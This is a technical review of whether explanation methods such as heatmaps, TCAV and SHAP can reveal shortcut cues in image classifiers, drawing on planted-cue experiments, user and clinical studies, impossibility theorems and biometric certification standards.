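For the blurred background, the similarity to the ideal heatmap was only 0.13 to 0.35, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps can't reliably reveal such a cue. There are two reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. The ideal heatmap covers the whole background, but a model could recognise blur from a few patches, and a heatmap that correctly marked only those patches would still score badly. The paper's appendix also gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, which is hard to reconcile with the main figures of 0.13 to 0.21. However, a different kind of check in the same study also failed on blur, which supports the conclusion.

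That check was TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept the examiner chooses. The examiner collects pictures with the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates them from other pictures, and measures how the score for a class changes along that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. It did not reliably detect the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results did not reveal that the model relied on a tag.

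Some methods propose the concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. Adebayo and colleagues checked how often the segmentation isolated their planted cues. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The last method ranks the training pictures by their influence on the model's answer to a given test picture. If the test picture has a tag and the model relies on tags, more of the top-ranked training pictures have tags too. The examiner can see this pattern only if they choose a tagged test picture. A standard quality measure for such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures from the correct class. This share rose for the faulty models, so it could give an examiner false confidence.

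These checks depend on which pictures the examiner has. Researchers found the copyright tag because many of the horse photographs had one. A laboratory that photographs its own test subjects in front of its own walls might never produce a picture with the manufacturer's cue. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and sound models' heatmaps for pictures without the tag. The average similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They interpret this as a failure to reveal the fault, although 0.32 is weak similarity by their own rule, so the heatmaps did differ. But two sound models trained separately may differ just as much, and the number is hard to interpret without that comparison.

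### A program that detects what people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, made the same criticism and replaced the similarity index with a count of correct answers. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a program to guess which kind of model an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Half of these 60 models didn't rely on the cue, so the program's accuracy reflects both hits and false alarms, and guessing would score 50%.

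The method has a basis in information theory. Call the two sets of explanations A and B. If an ideal program states a probability for each answer, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − JS(A, B)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If faulty and sound models produce the same explanations, JS is 0 and the program remains one full bit short of the answer, as with a coin toss. If the explanations never overlap, JS is 1 and the loss is zero. Real programs rarely came close enough to the ideal for this formula to hold, which is why the researchers report accuracy.

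The pictures were simple drawings of shapes, and the cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. The program did better than chance whether it used heatmaps, influential training pictures or automatically extracted concepts. On one of the two datasets, it often identified the faulty models from heatmaps with 100% accuracy. It was clearly less accurate when the cue was noise, which is consistent with the 2022 result on blur.

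The program could even identify faulty models from heatmaps of pictures that had no cue and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person. This is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' finding, because a heatmap can contain information about a shortcut without human examiners noticing it.

A certifier could not easily use such a program, however. The researchers trained it on 140 models, half of them with the planted cue, so it had learned how that particular cue changes the heatmaps. A person looking at the heatmaps would not know the cue. A certifier with one finished product would have to guess the cue and then train many similar models with and without it. If the certifier can name the cue, adding it to some test pictures and seeing whether the answers change is usually easier. The results also come from simple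 shapes, so they don't show that the method would work on faces.

Later tests of this kind, such as those by Achara and colleagues and by Bolaños and colleagues, have mostly checked one new method at a time. They don't overturn the finding about unsuspected cues.

### Students who had to judge a classifier

A person makes the final judgement of plausibility in most of these procedures, so experiments on people matter as much as experiments on heatmaps. The most frequently cited success comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs, in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless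 of the animal.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier labelled one wolf without snow a husky and one husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

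| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, and three independent evaluators decided whether each student had mentioned the snow. But no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The cue was also fairly easy to guess, because nearly half the students had already suspected the snow and the two errors in the sample strongly suggested it. The students never judged a good classifier, so the experiment gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate. Students who had just seen two errors and ten heatmaps might have distrusted a good classifier as well.

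Another experiment in the paper did include a better classifier. Both classifiers sorted texts about Christianity and atheism, but one had learned from email headers and names that don't occur elsewhere, while the other was trained on text with these removed. The first was right 94.0% of the time on the standard test and 57.3% on new web pages, and the second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of both classifiers side by side to people recruited online who had no expertise in machine learning. A hundred people saw each version of the explanations, and they were good at choosing the classifier that did better on the new pages, even though it had scored lower on the standard test.

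In a follow-up task, people marked words a classifier should not use. With the better method of choosing examples, they removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the participants agreed on 174 of those words. This suggests people can agree on plausibility when the features are words with a familiar meaning. A bright patch beside an ear is harder to judge, and most examiners of a finished biometric product have no cleaned version to compare it with.

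### What 200 people did with no warning

Adebayo and colleagues ran a user study with sound and faulty models. They told one group of participants about possible irrelevant cues and told the other group nothing. Of the 200 participants, 30 were machine learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings.

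| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned and saw TCAV results gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know the cue. That is a fair conclusion about rejecting a model, but the table shows that heatmaps had a weaker benefit. Among participants who had no warning, heatmaps lowered the faulty model's median from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. Influential training pictures lowered both medians, so they seem to have caused general doubt. A rating of 3 wouldn't stop a product from reaching the market,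 but an assessor could treat it as a reason to run an intervention.

With TCAV, the warning that irrelevant cues were possible also lowered the sound model's median from 4 to 3. An auditor whose job is to look for shortcuts may likewise become more suspicious of every model, including sound ones.

### Clinicians who had to judge patients

The largest of these experiments on people is a randomised medical trial. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They asked each participant to assess written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

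The clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from a model with a built-in bias. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see them with explanations. According to the trial's registry entry, as copied by Syfrah, each clinician met one of three biases:

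- The model always predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.
- It always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- It always predicted COPD when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

The explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps, which appeared when the model's score for a diagnosis was above 50 out of 100. The researchers meant the faults to be easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one example in which they presented an age-prediction model as a pneumonia model, and its heatmap marked bones outside the lungs. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the heatmap for the heart failure bias pointed to body fat. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, told the medical news outlet The Hospitalist that the model focused entirely on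 areas unrelated to the condition.

| Condition | Change in accuracy from baseline, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The biased model lowered this to 61.7%, mainly because the clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This isn't good evidence that the heatmaps helped, although the interval includes a recovery of more than half of the loss. These figures combine results for the three biases. The X-ray filter is a diffuse cue, like blur or camera noise, and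 a heatmap might be less useful for it than for age or weight.

The clinicians had little preparation for finding such faults. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, on the radiology site AuntMinnie, two thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and fewer than a third had used decision-support tools. They took the test as an online survey, which differs from work on a ward.

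Other medical studies test whether explanations improve decisions when nobody has deliberately built a fault into the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad heatmaps added, and the last increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more favourable result from experiments that included radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Neither result establishes whether a person can recognise a model that relies on a shortcut.

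### From students and clinicians to auditors

The students and the clinicians had different tasks, which may explain why their results seem opposite. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how it worked, so the students' task was to look for a suspicious pattern. Jabbour and colleagues asked the clinicians what was wrong with a patient. A clinician could notice an odd heatmap and still accept the prediction because the symptoms seemed to fit. Because the trial measured the diagnoses, more clinicians may have noticed the fault than the accuracy figures suggest.

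The students also saw the photographs as a set, which included two revealing errors. The clinicians saw cases one at a time, with biased and standard predictions in the same survey, and the researchers did not tell them which was which. A general rule such as "everyone over 80 has pneumonia" is much harder to infer from three cases than from several hundred.

An auditor's task is closer to the students' than to the clinicians'. Auditors judge the model, can examine many cases together, and should know that shortcuts exist. This is a reason to expect them to do better than the clinicians, but not to expect them to match the students' 25 out of 27. The husky classifier relied almost entirely on one visible cue that many students had already guessed, whereas an auditor may have to check a face detector that works well but also relies partly on JPEG compression. The participants in the 2022 study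 who were warned are probably a better guide, and heatmaps did not lead them to reject the faulty model.

None of these studies reports results for professional auditors. The 51 researchers and practitioners in the 2022 study come closest, but they made up only a quarter of the participants. A direct test would give auditors a mixture of sound models and models with planted cues, some of them diffuse, without saying how many of each were included. It would also need to control for the persuasive effect of having any explanation at all. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a suitable control, giving clinicians randomly shuffled explanations without telling them that the explanations were faulty.

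Such a test needs many models. An auditor who finds 18 of 20 planted cues has a hit rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The same uncertainty applies to false alarms, so the test would also need 20 sound models. A laboratory could reuse the models for several auditors if it changed the cues often enough that nobody learned what to look for.

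## What theory says a feature check can and cannot prove

With better heatmaps and training, auditors might find more of the planted cues, but some limits would remain even with perfect tools. A model can depend on the background without treating it as a sign of the class, and no finite number of tests covers every possible input.

### A background pixel that helps without predicting the label

Suppose a live-face detector receives only two pixels, one from the face and one from the wall behind it. Live skin reflects slightly more light than a printed photo, so the face pixel contains a signal z, which is +1 for a live face and −1 for a fake. It also contains the lighting η, which is −2 in a dim room, 0 in a normal one and +2 in a bright one. The wall pixel contains only the lighting:

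face pixel = z + η

wall pixel = η

The three lighting levels are equally common for live faces and fakes, so the wall pixel alone predicts the label no better than guessing. The face pixel alone allows an accuracy of 67% at best. A value of 1, for instance, could come from a live face in normal light or a fake in bright light, and the wall pixel shows which it is. The best model therefore subtracts one pixel from the other:

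score = face pixel − wall pixel = z + η − η = z

This model is always right. The wall pixel has no association with the label, but its weight is equal in size and opposite in sign to the face pixel's.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The example comes from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), except for the face and the numbers (XAI means explainable AI). Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, name lighting as a possible suppressor in image classification. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) refers specifically to the lighting of the background.

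A heatmap would highlight the wall. The table shows the relevance that the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation assigns for a live face, which scores 1 in any light.

| Room | Face pixel | Wall pixel | Relevance of face | Relevance of wall | Wall's share, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | 67% |
| Normal | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0% |
| Bright | 3 | 2 | +3 | −2 | 40% |

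The detector does the same subtraction each time, but the wall's share ranges from zero to two thirds. In the dim room, the face appears to count against "live" and the wall to count for it, so an examiner could easily conclude that the detector recognises live people by the wall.

The size of the weight doesn't help identify a suppressor either. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version in which the two features can record the disturbance at different strengths. If the wall pixel recorded the lighting at half strength, the best model would have to give it a weight of −2, twice the size of the face pixel's.

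Most attribution methods behave this way. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for the scores in a slightly more general version with random noise, and found that gradients, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero score. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the other features. The usual test of a heatmap removes the highlighted pixels and measures the loss of accuracy. It would not reveal a problem here, because removing the suppressor lowers accuracy. *Feature salience* (2026) gives this as a reason not to use such tests to validate methods for finding shortcuts.

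### What a background swap would show

Swapping the background would also flag the wall. If an examiner pastes in a wall from another photograph, with lighting η′, the score becomes z + η − η′. When the new lighting is unrelated to the old, accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. An examiner who compared only the original and edited photographs would report that the detector depends heavily on the background.

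However, the background gap would be zero if measured as Xiao and colleagues did. A wall from another live photograph is no more likely to match the lighting on the face than a wall from a fake, so accuracy is 67% on both same-class and random composites. The model with the grey and white walls had a gap of 48 points. In these two examples, at least, the same-class control distinguishes a suppressor from a shortcut, which neither the heatmap nor the plain swap can do.

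If the examiner changes the lamp in the room instead of editing the picture, both pixels change and the score stays at z. Haufe and colleagues point out that in a nearly identical example the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor, even though the model needs it. They argue that such examples call into question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature.

### When the dependence is a fault

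The detector's use of the wall is a fault only if the face and the wall can be lit differently. In a photo booth where the same fixed lamps light both, the subtraction removes a disturbance and does no harm. On a phone, the screen may light the face but not a distant wall, and video software may replace the background altogether. The subtraction then adds errors that a model without it would not make.

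An attacker can also separate the two on purpose. A fake in normal light has a face pixel of −1. If the attacker hangs a dark cloth behind it that lowers the wall pixel to −2, the score is −1 − (−2) = 1, and the detector accepts the fake as live. This is a security fault, though not a shortcut in the usual sense, because the training data contained no link between the wall and the label. A statement of which features the task justifies would therefore have to cover corrections such as subtracting the wall pixel, and when they are acceptable.

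Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to give a feature a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. A method called Pattern meets this condition in the example. It scores each pixel by its covariance with the model's output, so the face pixel gets 1 and the wall pixel gets 0. These scores are right for someone who wants to know whether the wall is a sign of the class, but they would give no warning about the dark cloth.

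Pattern can also produce a false alarm. If the wall is correlated with the label in the data but the model uses only the face, the wall still has a non-zero covariance with the output. Haufe and colleagues describe an association with the label as necessary but not sufficient for importance. An examiner has to check separately whether the wall is correlated with the label and whether changing the wall changes the output.

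The same ambiguity affects searches that start from a named attribute, such as the patient's sex. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to correct the marker. In the experiments by Achara and colleagues, the researchers made sex correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. To someone who didn't know this, evidence that a model represents sex could indicate either a shortcut or a sensible correction.

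An examiner can't tell which it is from the model alone. Haufe and colleagues argue that the examiner needs to know how the data came about, including which variables affect which others. *cc-Shapley* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating suppression as a form of collider bias. In the example, the face pixel is the collider because both the label and the lighting affect it. The lighting helps predict the label only once the face pixel is known.

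### A question that some attributions cannot answer

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution can tell how the output would respond to a change in that feature. This problem is more basic and doesn't depend on how the data were generated. For a suspected shortcut such as a watermark, the question is whether the output changes at all when the watermark's pixels change within a given range.

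Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions of all features add up to the model's output for the picture minus its average output for a reference, such as a black picture or the training data.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients and LIME are outside the theorem, and Grad-CAM is not complete in general.

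If a model's only feature is the brightness of the wall, which is 10 in the picture and 0 in the reference, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 10 minus the output at 0. That difference does not show whether the output changes when the brightness varies between 9 and 11, which is what the examiner wants to know.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 9 | Output at 10 | Output at 11 | Attribution | Changes between 9 and 11? |
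|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond differently near the picture, while B and C respond the same way there but have different attributions. The attribution correctly measures the difference between the picture and the reference, but the examiner asked how the model responds near the picture.

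Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any picture, any feature and any pair of local behaviours. In terms of hits and false alarms, whatever rule the examiner applies to the attribution,

lowest hit rate over all sensitive models ≤ highest false alarm rate over all insensitive models

A coin toss reaches this limit exactly, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem assumes that the reference includes values outside the range in question, as a black picture usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include, for any piecewise linear function, a model that behaves as required near the picture and follows that function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

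The theorem concerns the worst case, so some SHAP heatmaps may still do better than guessing. Ordinary training may never produce the models used in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten networks for each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so they are weaker evidence on whether a heatmap can identify a whole wall.

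### What direct testing can answer

An intervention can answer the question, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs of the model a guarantee would take. They assume that the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input. The examiner tries n random changes of size up to δ and reports a dependence if any of them moves the output noticeably. This never flags a model that ignores the feature. If the feature can move the output by at least ε, the chance of detecting it is

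1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in one pixel and a 1% change in the output, the bracket is 0.6, and five runs are enough for a 92% chance. For ten pixels that can change independently, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 20 pixels would take about 200 million on the same assumptions. The background of an ordinary photograph has thousands of pixels, and these counts are for a single photograph.

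Direct testing therefore can't rule out every possible change to the background. Testing specified changes takes little compute. For example, replacing the wall with each of 50 others takes 50 runs per photograph, however many pixels the wall has. The assumption about L also matters less here, because the examiner measures the effects of those 50 changes instead of inferring them from other changes.

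### Later work on the limits of explanations

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond SHAP and integrated gradients. It starts with the set of models someone considers possible and keeps those that give the observed answer for one input. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows those models to a less complex set, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels.

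By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because one can bend any such function in a tiny area around the input until its gradient matches the explanation, without changing its values at the other inputs. This is consistent with the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that gradients reliably show the effect of very small changes, since the gradient is correct at the input but doesn't limit the model's behaviour elsewhere.

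Günther and colleagues also show that gradients become informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's output and gradient change slowly. SHAP becomes informative for decision trees of limited depth. An explanation is also informative if it holds for a whole region around the input. Their proofs concern tabular data, and they leave the consequences for images to later work.

These results are compatible with the planted-cue experiments. The program by Cardozo and colleagues could succeed because it only had to choose between two narrow groups of similar models, while a certifier must consider a much larger set. *XAudit* (2022) also found that explanations reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst cases remained bad.

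*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complex functions and offer no clear way forward. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and adds a positive result for attributions to groups. Treating the wall as one group makes sense for other reasons, but the earlier theorem still applies, because Bilodeau and colleagues also extend it to groups.

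In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that if two features carry nearly the same information, retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The preprint warrants some caution because it describes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. Its main point is still relevant to certification, since two detectors trained on the same data could be equally accurate while one relies on the wall and the other on the face. A feature check on one version may therefore not apply to the next.

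Agreement between several attribution methods cannot replace an intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and other methods with the effects of directly changing a language model's internal features. Methods that agreed with each other did not match those effects any better. Similar methods can share the same error, and this probably also applies to face detectors.

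### Why "not found" differs from "absent"

If a well-controlled background swap changes a detector's answer, that proves the answer depended on the background in that photograph. Even a thousand swaps that leave the answer unchanged don't prove that the detector ignores backgrounds, because a model could pass any finite set of tests and still react to the background in some other picture. Extending the result to untested pictures requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the output can change as the picture changes.

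Random sampling gives weaker assurance. If one background in 1,000 changes a detector's answer, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen backgrounds has a 37% chance of including no such background. The examiner can set an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on how common these backgrounds are in the population sampled, but can't conclude that there are none. An attacker doesn't choose backgrounds at random, so even a very low rate may offer little protection.

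A check can also miss a cue that it does test. Suppose a detector labels a photograph "live" if it finds either a grey wall or the warm tint of office lamps, and the live test photographs have both. Removing either cue alone doesn't change the label, because the other remains. The examiner would conclude that the detector uses neither cue, although it uses nothing else. Adding a grey wall to a fake would reveal the fault. If the detector required both cues, adding only one to a fake would have no effect, but the examiner could find the fault by removing one from a live photograph. An examiner should therefore test both adding and removing cues, but can't try every combination, since 20 suspected cues have more than a million.

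Averages can also hide a dependence. If a swap turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 10% of the answers have changed.

An audited company that supplies its own explanations can make them look acceptable without changing how its model behaves. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied whether an auditor could check such explanations using only a sample of inputs, answers and explanations. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold in a region around the input, so the auditor needs several inputs from that region to check it. If a region contains one in a million of the pictures in use, an auditor with 10,000 random pictures has about a 1% chance of finding a second picture in it. With complex inputs, the regions are often far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von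 Luxburg conclude that the auditor would need more access, for instance to the model's parameters or training data.

### The claim that a check can support

A feature check can support a claim about how a classifier responds to a specific change in a specific cue, for a specific population of inputs. For example, it might support the claim that a detector changes its answer for 2% of the photographs taken at one company's entrances when the wall behind the face is replaced with one of 50 specified walls and the light on the face stays the same.

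Each part of the claim limits what a buyer can infer from it. The claim names the wall, but the detector may also use JPEG compression. The stated change matters because the two-pixel detector would fail this test but pass one in which the examiner changed the lamp for the whole room. The stated population excludes an attacker who puts a dark cloth behind the fake, unless the examiner adds photographs of fakes taken that way.

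## What standards, audit catalogues and EU law ask for now

Manufacturers have little reason to pay for a feature check unless a buyer, a certification scheme or a law requires one. The standards, audit catalogues and EU laws that applied to biometric products in December 2026 mostly require evidence of how often a product makes errors. Some also require a description of how the model works or what its training data contain, but these requirements are too general to oblige anyone to test whether the model relies on the background.

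### Biometric standards

ISO and IEC, the international organisations that set most biometric testing rules, cover performance testing in ISO/IEC 19795. The 2021 edition of Part 1 sets out how to plan a test, collect samples from people and report error rates. Part 10, from 2024, adds methods for comparing error rates between demographic groups. Both parts evaluate the system's outputs, so a vendor can complete a test without knowing which features the model uses.

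ISO/IEC 30107-3, last revised in 2023, covers presentation attack detection. It groups fakes made in the same way, such as photos from one kind of printer, into "species". The tester calculates a separate error rate for each species:

attack error rate = fakes classified as live / fakes presented

A second rate is the share of live people that the detector wrongly classifies as fakes. The standard defines how to measure and report these rates but sets no pass mark.

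Reporting by species makes some shortcuts easier to notice. Suppose a laboratory presents 150 fakes of each of five species, and the detector accepts 60 of one species and none of the others. The average error rate is 8%, but the rate for the worst species is 40%. This doesn't show why the detector fails on that species, but it helps the examiner decide which fakes to investigate.

ISO/IEC 19989, from 2020, comes closer to a feature check. It adapts the Common Criteria, a general scheme for certifying IT security, to biometric systems. The evaluator looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them, and rates the time, expertise and equipment an attack would take. An evaluator who suspected that a live-face detector compares the face with the wall behind it could hang a dark cloth behind a fake face and see whether the detector accepts the fake. But the evaluator has to think of this test, and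 a successful attack is evidence of a vulnerability regardless of which features the model used.

ISO/IEC 20059, from 2025, sets out how to evaluate recognition systems' resistance to morphs. The basic test is whether a morph matches fresh photographs of both people blended into it. Here again, the standard covers the result of a comparison and not the features behind it.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to log in without passwords, runs a certification programme for biometric components. The programme sets limits on false acceptances, false rejections and successful presentation attacks, and independent laboratories run the tests. According to the summary by Berghoff and colleagues, the speaker who proposed feature checks at the October 2021 workshop named the schemes of FIDO, NIST/ISO and the Common Criteria, and considered the problems specific to machine learning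 "not completely in scope".

### What a laboratory's own samples reveal

A laboratory test can reveal a shortcut even without a feature check, because the laboratory doesn't reuse the manufacturer's data. An accredited laboratory (one whose competence an outside body has confirmed) recruits its own test subjects, makes its own fakes and presents them to the finished product's sensor. Cues specific to the manufacturer's data then usually no longer correlate with the label.

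The wall model from the first section learned that live faces have a grey wall behind them and fakes a white one. The laboratory tests live people and fakes in front of the same wall. If the wall is grey, the model accepts all the fakes, and if it is white, the model rejects all the live people. Either way, the product fails the test, even if no one suspects that the model relies on the wall.

Verification systems need a more careful argument. Take a system that compares two photographs by the formula

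similarity = 0.8 · face similarity + 0.2 · background similarity

and accepts a claim if the result is above 0.55. Let the face similarity be 0.9 for two photographs of one person and 0.5 for two different people, and the background similarity 1 for the same room and 0 for different rooms.

| | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Different people | 0.60 | 0.40 |

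In a collection of pictures from people's homes, photographs of the same person often show the same room, while photographs of different people don't. Same-person pairs then score 0.92 and different-person pairs score 0.40, so the system looks excellent. In a laboratory where everyone sits in the same room, different-person pairs score 0.60, and the system accepts impostors.

This works only if the laboratory keeps the product's own threshold. The shared room adds 0.2 to every score, so a tester who calculated an equal error rate would raise the threshold by 0.2 and miss the fault. The speaker verification experiment by Sahidullah and colleagues included no pairs of different speakers from the same recording, which are the voice equivalent of the bottom left cell. A laboratory could easily record such pairs.

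If the product's own sensor captures both live people and fakes and saves them in the same way, the detector also can't use compression to tell them apart. Morphs, however, reach the detector as files, so a laboratory that saves its morphs as PNGs and its genuine photographs as JPEGs would reproduce the cue that Grommelt and colleagues found in datasets of generated images.

A laboratory's fakes can share other cues with the manufacturer's fakes. The table covers the main examples from earlier sections, though each outcome depends on how the test is designed.

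| Shortcut | Situation in the laboratory | Does the test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A grey wall counts as a sign of a live face | Live people and fakes appear in front of the same wall | Yes |
| The room counts as a sign of identity | Different people sit in the same room | Yes, at the product's own threshold |
| Compression counts as a sign of a genuine image | One camera saves both classes alike | Yes, but not if the laboratory saves its morphs differently |
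| A pin counts as a sign of a printed photo | The laboratory also pins up its photos | Only if someone holds some photos by hand |
| A short silence counts as a sign of a synthetic voice | The laboratory's speech generators also start at once | Only if the laboratory changes the silence |

In the last two rows, the cue comes from the usual way of making a fake, so new fakes made in good faith tend to contain it too. Attackers don't have to make fakes the usual way, and they may have noticed that the pin exposes their fakes.

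Sample size is a further limit. If a detector rejects all 150 fakes of one species, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for that species is about 2%. That figure applies to fakes made and presented in the same way, in the same room. For verification, 245 people form 29,890 different pairs. With no false acceptances among them, the upper limit would be near 1 in 10,000 if the pairs were independent. They aren't quite independent, because each person appears in 244 of them, and all the pairs may share one background.

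### Audit catalogues for AI

Catalogues for AI in general cover more of a model's development than the biometric standards do. In 2022, Berghoff and colleagues tried to record how much of this auditors could already examine. Their readiness matrix has rows for the phases of a system's life and for its surroundings, such as the organisation that runs it. Its seven columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell has a score from 0 (auditors can't examine this at all) to 10 (they can examine it fully).

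The people who drew up the matrix based the scores on their experience and intuition, and warned readers not to overrate the results. For each cell, they scored the applications in the ten workshop talks and kept the highest score. This method favours interpretability, because one talk presented a network that steers a car with so few artificial neurons that people can follow its operation in detail. Interpretability was still among the four aspects with the most work left, along with security, safety and robustness. Traceability and risk management scored best because auditors could adapt methods they already used for other software. The group planned to write proper scoring rules within a year and thought breakthroughs towards full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

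Fraunhofer IAIS, a different institute from the one that co-hosted the workshop, has its own assessment catalogue. Much of its content depends on the application, because a program that screens job applicants needs different quality criteria from one that inspects car bodies. The developer analyses the risks, sets targets and argues that the measures taken are sufficient. A feature check would fit well into such an argument, but it would be included only if the developer or the assessor had identified a shortcut as a risk.

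The inspection company TÜV Austria relies more on statistics. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe its catalogue, which dates from 2019 and which auditors have since revised after examining systems in production. At its core are three requirements:

- a precise statistical definition of the application domain, meaning the inputs the system will receive in use
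- minimum performance levels that depend on the risk
- a statistical test of those levels on independent samples from the application domain.

This approach would catch many shortcuts by their effects. If the wall is unrelated to the label in the application domain, the wall model gets about 500 of 1,000 independent samples right, which falls below any sensible minimum. The auditor would know that the model doesn't work, but not that it relies on the wall.

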